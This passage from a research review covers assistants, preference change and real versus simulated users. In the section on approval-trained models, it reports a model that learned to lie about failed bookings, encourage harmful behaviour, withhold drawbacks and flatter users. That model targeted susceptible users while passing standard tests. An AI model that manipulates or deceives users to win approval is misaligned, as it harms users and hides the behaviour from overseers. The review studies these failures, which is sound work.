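| Plan | Judged by the initial taste | Judged by the taste at each meal | Judged by the final taste |
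|---|---|---|---|
| Salad twice | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Pizza twice | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Burger twice | −10 | 5 | 20 |

An assistant that serves the person's initial taste should make salad, one that serves the current taste should make pizza, and one that serves the final taste should make burgers. The last two columns also rely on a pizza lover's 8 meaning the same as a salad lover's 8, which is hard to check even when both are the same person at different times.

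### Why these rules steer people or freeze them

A system that aims to satisfy whatever tastes a person has at each moment can gain by accepting a small loss at first to make the person easier to please. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy content and gains 100 each time afterwards, while leaving him alone gains nothing. By the third showing, it is ahead. They prove that, in a simple class of problems with a one-way change of preference, influencing the person becomes the best policy over a long enough period if it leads to a higher average reward than is possible without influence. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have nearly this aim.

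Serving the person's final taste is worse in this respect, because it ignores their earlier objections. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people judge an answer after it may already have flattered or misled them.

Serving people's initial preferences avoids this reward for changing their minds, but it can also keep those preferences from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to win him back if he loses interest. Serving initial preferences can also push people away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition turns him into a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is.

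Planning less far ahead only partly solves the problem. A system that considers only the next step gains nothing from Bob's later enthusiasm, but it may choose clickbait because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust.

### Whose wishes should count?

One answer is to follow the person's present wishes, which the assistant can ask about. This respects the person's right to change their mind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that holding people to their past values can block experiences that would help them grow. In its simulations, stronger anchoring to past preferences left people worse off. It cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to give some weight to past, present and future selves, but someone must still choose the weights. The weakness of following present wishes is that the assistant may have produced them.

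Another answer is to follow the wishes a person would endorse on reflection. This works well when a wish rests on a factual mistake. But Carroll and colleagues note that someone has to decide which reflective state is the right one, which is itself a moral judgement. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises the everyday version of the problem: whether an AI companion should satisfy a user's immediate preferences or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit. An assistant that challenges people too readily would replace their judgement with its own.

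A more cautious assistant could try to avoid influencing the person. To do so, it might have to leave their preferences exactly as they would have been without it. In many of Carroll and colleagues' examples, this means doing nothing. It would also rule out much of the value of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. It is also hard to know how the person would have changed anyway. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes how preferences also shift with age, circumstances and people's own actions. Keeping options open, as in the third view, would at least leave more of the choice to the person.

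Carroll and colleagues propose a compromise that lets the assistant influence someone only if the result would be at least as good as inaction under every preference state the person could reach. What this rule allows depends on what would have happened without the assistant. In the dinner example, suppose the person would otherwise have eaten something that scores 0 under every taste. The rule then excludes burgers but allows salad and pizza. If the person would otherwise have made salad, the rule allows only salad, because any other meal would score lower under the salad lover's taste. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction.

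The last answer is to accept influence the person has agreed to. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) suggests that people have "preference-change preferences", or wishes about how their preferences may be changed. Someone might welcome a course that teaches them to enjoy vegetables but object to subliminal messages with the same effect. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) similarly holds that influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and allows informed refusal.

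Consent seems the most workable of these answers when the person understands the method and can stop at any time. It doesn't settle Alice's case, since she agreed to have her later requests refused and then withdrew her consent. An assistant could also influence whether a person agrees. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to express a person's wishes about how their preferences change, because its rewards don't score the change from one preference state to another. They suggest adding rewards that do.

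### Systems trained on approval

A system can learn to influence people without anyone intending it, if its training rewards it for their approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with a language model that had already had safety training, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Simulated users talked to it and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used 128,000 opening prompts in four settings, and the model learned harmful behaviour in all of them:

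- in therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs;
- when a booking failed, it said the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip;
- when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead;
- on political questions, it agreed strongly with the user, however extreme their views.

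In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 percent would, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them in this way, while behaving properly with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

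The users were all programs, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows what a model can learn from such users, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Also, falsely reporting a booking wins the user's approval without changing what the user wants. The advice setting is closer to this section's problem, but there the harmful choice led to a pleasant experience and better ratings, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

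*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for related patterns in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. A language model flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

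Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them. Users rated conversations with signs of such regret below average, but rated those in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs above average. People may not give a conversation a lower rating for influence they haven't noticed.

These ratings don't show that training on approval caused the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. They had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how often Claude gave disempowering ones. Such a model may therefore be safer than raw user approval, but it didn't correct the problem.

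*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report from a team running a commercial chatbot, describes other faults in user approval. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom gave one to an early clarifying question. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore gave higher scores to long answers than to clarifying questions. The team decided not to use the predictions directly as a training reward. An assistant trained on them might have learned to stop asking people what they want, and the fifth view is based on asking.

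There is also evidence that chatbots can change people's values when someone sets them up to do so. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations made participants' moral judgements stricter or more lenient, depending on the condition. The changes lasted at least two weeks and grew over that time. Williams and colleagues show that training a chatbot to win approval can reward it for influencing users, but neither study shows a deployed assistant changing users' values because of such training.

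### Robots that steer people on purpose

Some researchers build robots that deliberately influence people. These robots go further than Ghose and colleagues' robot, which acts to make people reveal a goal they already have. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, an Overcooked agent may put a plate near its partner to prompt them to serve the soup.

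Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tried to keep drivers slow and defensive around an autonomous car. Twenty people drove a simulated car alongside three versions of it, meeting each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. All three influenced drivers at first, but two lost their influence as drivers adapted to them. The third, which accounted for this adaptation, continued to slow drivers down on the highway and cross ahead of them at the intersection. It also had the fewest collisions at the intersection, but not on the highway.

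Sagheb and colleagues defend such designs by arguing that robots inevitably influence the people around them, and often need to. A car that always gives way, for example, may teach people to drive aggressively. They conclude that designers should control this influence instead of leaving it to chance. That is a good reason to study influence, but it doesn't show that people would accept every method. Drivers found the most influential car harder to predict. In a related test, a drone got 11 people to give way more often partly by keeping them unsure of its goal, which is hard to reconcile with informed consent. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) describes a more open approach, in which a robot displays its intended target so that the person can choose another, and argues that this promotes transparency, predictability and trust.

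Other designs limit when the robot may influence the person. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) lets a robot arm influence which object a person reaches for, but only when the robot has a safe way to back out. In 1,000 simulated trials, this robot finished in 1.9 seconds on average, and collisions occurred in 1.9 percent of trials. A robot that prepared for the worst the person might do averaged 2.6 seconds, with collisions in 1.4 percent of trials.

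*Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests a robot that follows the person's lead when they seem to have chosen a goal, and steers them toward an efficient one only when they hesitate. Twenty-one people played a game in which they collected diamonds with the robot. They collected 17.1 per game on average, compared with 15.2 with a robot that always worked around their choice and 18.9 with one that ignored them and went for the nearest diamond. Even so, 47 percent gave their top ranking to the robot that steered them only when they hesitated, and 19 percent gave it to the one that ignored them.

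## Do the results hold with real people?

The diamond game showed that people may not prefer the robot they score highest with, so a good team score doesn't always mean the help went well. Studies with people therefore also measure how the partners worked together.

### What goes wrong in a mixed team

Collisions are the easiest failure to count. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) count every blocked attempt to move as a collision and divide the total by the number of soups delivered. Twelve collisions come to three per delivery if the team delivers four soups, but only two if it delivers six, so the figure can improve just because the team works faster.

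Many collisions come from mismatched conventions. They can continue even when both partners try to adapt. Suppose two people meet on the same side of a corridor, and each switches sides with a probability of one half at every step. They get past each other only if exactly one of them moves, which has a probability of

½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½

so they need two attempts on average. If both use the same probability, no other value does better. But if one always stays put and the other always moves, one attempt is enough. The pair needs a leader, and often nobody has settled who that is. Researchers can look for unclear leadership in who does which job and how the division changes over time.

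Badly timed help shows up when people interrupt the assistant or take over. The effort of checking its work is harder to see. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, include some of it when they score coding agents with simulated users:

adjusted success = share of goals met × (messages the real user sent + 1) ÷ (messages the simulated user sent + 1)

If an agent meets 60 percent of the goals, but the simulated user needs eight messages after the opening request where the real user needed five, the score is 0.6 × 6 ÷ 9, or 40 percent. The score still leaves out the time a person spends reading code without replying.

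Questionnaires can capture some of what the logs don't record. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* asked players about workload, trust, fluency and satisfaction after each game, and Zhang and colleagues asked whether the agent "frequently got in my way". *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) instead measured how much each player relied on the other's actions. It paired leading Overcooked agents with people and with programs that imitated people, and found little reliance in either case, even when scores were high. An agent can score well by making soup on its own, without cooperating much with the person.

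### Forty people in five kitchens

Kang and colleagues propose a new way to create varied training partners. They penalise each partner for getting close to certain states of the game:

partner's reward = game reward − α × sum over blocked states of [1 ÷ (distance from that state + a small constant)]

where α sets the size of the penalty. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, a partner might learn to take a different route to avoid the penalty. The final agent practises in the ordinary game, half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners, and doesn't know which states are blocked. Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a plate, would make the partner nearly useless, so the method chooses such states less often as training goes on.

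The researchers first tried this on a task in which four agents must reach four different squares. There are 24 ways to assign the squares, so agents that trained separately often choose conflicting assignments. Agents trained with ordinary self-play scored 990 with familiar partners and 77 with new ones. With new partners, agents trained with fictitious co-play scored 236, and those trained with state blocking scored 957.

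Forty people then each played 35 one-minute games of Overcooked, with agents from seven training methods in each of five kitchens. They didn't know which method had produced their partner, and the order varied. Scores with people were generally lower than scores between AI agents, which Kang and colleagues attribute to differences in the participants' Overcooked experience. The state-blocking agents scored highest in all five kitchens, while the other methods did well only in some. The state-blocking agents also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and people who had just played with them agreed most strongly, on a seven-point scale, that "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team."

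Each person tried every method, so differences in skill between participants can't easily explain the ranking. But the researchers tuned α and the number of blocked states for each kitchen, which may have favoured their method. One minute is also little time to learn a partner's habits. Everyone wanted to deliver soup, so the study tested how well the agents coordinated, not whether they could work out a person's goal.

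### Twenty games with the same partner

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, studied play over a longer period by having 18 pairs of people and 23 human-AI pairs each play 20 games in one small Overcooked kitchen. The AI had trained by self-play and did not change during the study.

The human pairs improved steadily. Teams of a person and the AI showed no significant change in score, even though the person made a growing share of the deliveries. These teams also scored well below two copies of the AI playing together, which delivered about 7.5 dishes per game.

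McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the AI could do most of the work alone, so the person's improvement hardly affected the total. If the AI delivers five dishes and the person two in an early game, then the AI delivers three and the person four in a later one, the person is doing more but the team still delivers seven. Two people, by contrast, had to develop a shared strategy from scratch. Both partners were adapting, as in the corridor, but they had 20 games to settle into roles. In the mixed teams, only the person could adapt.

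This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. McDonald and Gonzalez recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, and they describe the experiments as proof-of-concept demonstrations of their software. The AI was also trained with plain self-play, which many later methods improve on. The result is most useful as a warning that team scores can miss changes in how the work is divided, because the scores here stayed flat while the division of work changed.

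### When a language model plays the user

Most tests of language-model assistants in the fifth view use another language model to simulate the person. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (September 2025) noted that few studies had yet directly compared simulated users with real ones. Two 2026 studies did so using τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. The user gets a written task, such as returning an order, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database.

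Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. Most of the general-purpose models made the tasks easier, and with some of them its success rate reached 77.8 percent. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers:

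| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give more details at once and complain less than real customers. An agent that has dealt only with simulated customers has little practice helping someone who writes "Hi, I need a return" and gets annoyed at the next question.

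A better model or prompt doesn't easily fix this. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator's overall resemblance to people from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. A prompt that told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave made some of its habits more realistic, but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks. The agent failed more often with four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models followed their instructions poorly, so a simulator that is harder to help isn't necessarily more realistic.

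Simulated users are also doubtful judges. GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings than people did for being human-like, and higher ratings for willingness to use it again. People's judgments also differed from the automatic check of the database. Of the conversations the check marked as failures, people considered 70.6 percent successful, and of those it marked as successes, they considered 33 percent failures or only partly successful. Neither the check nor people's judgment is a perfect standard. A customer, for example, can't see the database and may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order.

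In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 shopping tasks with a GPT-4o agent. They spread the tasks evenly over six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated user, so the average success rate in simulation was 50 percent by design. With American participants it was 45.2 percent. The two averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The agent succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 percent.

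Chance probably explains part of the first gap. The researchers used the same five simulated runs both to sort the tasks and to compare with the results from real people. An agent that completes a task 30 percent of the time will fail it five times in a row about 17 percent of the time, and the task will then seem easier when anyone tries it again. Chance explains less of the drop from 60 to 39 percent.

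The gap also depended on who the people were. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The agent's success rate with people in the three other countries did not differ significantly from its rate with young speakers of Standard American English. Testing with a single simulated user can't show such differences. The agent's success rate over all 115 shopping tasks also varied with the model used to simulate the user, from 67.0 to 75.9 percent across four models.

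The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2 percent of the failures with people and 40.0 percent of those with simulated users. An assistant that is supposed to help with unclear goals has to handle users' slips and misunderstandings, so a simulator that produces fewer of them leaves out many of the cases in which a person most needs help.

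Both studies gave people a written goal and asked them to act it out, so the comparisons provide little evidence about people who are still deciding what they want. Recorded coding sessions are better in this respect because the developers had their own goals. Kim and colleagues build a simulator of the developer from each recording, with a list of what the developer wanted and what led them to ask for it. Another language model judged how closely the simulator's replies matched the developer's real ones. The simulator scored 53.2 out of 100 for single replies and 44.9 for three in a row.

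Simpler simulators did worse. One that knew only the developer's goals and standards asked for something too early in 77.5 percent of its sessions. Another mostly followed a script of the real messages, and in 96.1 percent of its sessions it let the agent carry on at least once when the developer would have stepped in.

The timing of requests can change which assistant looks best. Kim and colleagues used their simulator to compare five models on 58 tasks. GPT-6 Sol came first on tasks where no request depended on what happened during the work, and fourth on the rest. It also came first when the opening request was detailed, while Claude Opus 5.5 came first when the opening request was brief. Each model tried each task only once, so chance may explain some of the order. But a company that tests models on simulated users who state every request at the start could choose the wrong model for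 people who add requests later.

When 16 developers read replays of their own sessions, they marked 49 percent of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38 percent as partly like them and 13 percent as not like them.

These studies suggest that *LHAW* and similar tests probably overstate the gains from asking questions, because simulated users give clear and complete answers more readily than real people do. A comparison between two assistants may be more reliable than either one's score, but only if the simulator's habits don't favour one of them. Unlike the other studies of the fifth view, *CollabLLM* had real people try its assistant.

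### People at work

Randomised workplace trials tend to measure how much people produce. The largest one here, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju, 2025), assigned 2,234 people to work on advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The human-AI teams made 50 percent more ads per worker than the human-only teams. Their text was better, their images were worse, and their ads were more alike. The ads then appeared about five million times on the social network X. Better text brought more clicks and longer viewing, and better images improved the cost per click.

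This is good evidence about output, but not about help with an unclear goal, since everyone knew that the task was to make ads. The ads were more similar when workers delegated more to the AI, so some workers may have given up an idea of their own and settled for what the agent produced, though the reported results don't show whether they did.

Usage logs are more relevant to the problem of unclear goals. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Most used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back on its finished work in 45.7 percent.

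The pushback category includes rejections, corrections and reports that something didn't work, so many cases may reflect bugs rather than a misunderstood goal. Similarly, only 59.4 percent of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved versions, but developers may have discarded the rest because it was faulty or because they no longer needed it. The figure also varies with the sample. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites 44 percent from an earlier analysis of 6,000 sessions.

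The logs suggest that developers more often work out their requirements gradually than change their goals. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* also describes a study of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined it as they went. Baumann and colleagues had a language model sort their own sessions by type of user. The most common type corrected the agent in detail but kept the same goal. The type that changed the goal partway through accounted for 4.6 percent of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0 percent of the others. Each session got only one label, so these figures miss some changes of mind. Even so, the repeated revisions in tests like IntentFlux are probably more extreme than what most developers do.

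A survey of developers provides the most direct evidence on when an agent should check in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers step in mainly when an agent departs from the intent, scope or direction of the task. Among those who chose misunderstanding as a reason to intervene, 66 percent wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, a larger share than among the other respondents. The survey shows what developers say they want when instructions are unclear, but it did not test whether the extra questions would help them.

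Frequent checks can also defeat their purpose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve every step stop paying close attention to what they approve. In another Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code work without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, this rose to more than 40 percent among the most experienced users, while interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 percent.

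So experienced users seem to approve fewer steps in advance and interrupt more often once the work is under way. They may have learned when to intervene, or they may be giving the agent harder tasks. People who dislike working this way may also have quit using the product before becoming experienced. A low rate of interruptions is just as hard to interpret, because it can mean that the help is good or that nobody is watching.

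### Which results have reached people

The table compares some of the main results for programs with the evidence from people.

| Result | With programs | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a goal from actions saves work | Yes | Yes, in small games and simulated tasks with 10 to 16 people each, including AssistanceZero |
| Varied practice works better than self-play alone | Yes | Yes, in Overcooked, including state blocking and Cross-Environment Co-Play |
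| Adapting to a partner's habits improves the score | In some kitchens | Yes, in studies of 36 and 119 people |
| Stopping before unpredictable code makes suggestions more useful | Yes | Partly: most of the 18 programmers preferred Empower |
| Training over several turns makes a chatbot more helpful | Yes | Yes, with 201 people writing documents |
| Reading actions as deliberate teaching improves the assistant's guesses | Yes | No, with demonstrations from 60 people |
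| A switch detector speeds up recognition of a new target | It caught at least 96.9% of simulated switches | Little or no gain in most recorded tasks |
| Sorting past actions after a switch finds the new goal sooner | Yes, in 870 changes of dish | Only one demonstration, by a researcher |
| Testing whether a partner will follow raises the score | Yes, if the partner can adapt | Not tested |
| Scoring a person's power by the goals they can reach avoids useless options | Yes, in worked examples and a small grid | Not tested |
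| Asking questions uncovers silent changes of mind | Yes | Not tested |

In the first three rows, the researchers usually gave people a goal, and most people kept it throughout. The evidence is therefore stronger for coordination and for recognising a settled goal than for helping someone whose goal changes.

The two results that largely failed to carry over both depended on people behaving in ways the system was built or trained to handle. The simulated teachers chose their actions exactly as the robot's model predicted, and the switch detector did best on movements like those in its training data. At least one of the untested results has a similar dependence. The simulated users in Drift-Bench++ reveal a silent change of mind when the agent asks, but a real user may not realise that anything has changed.
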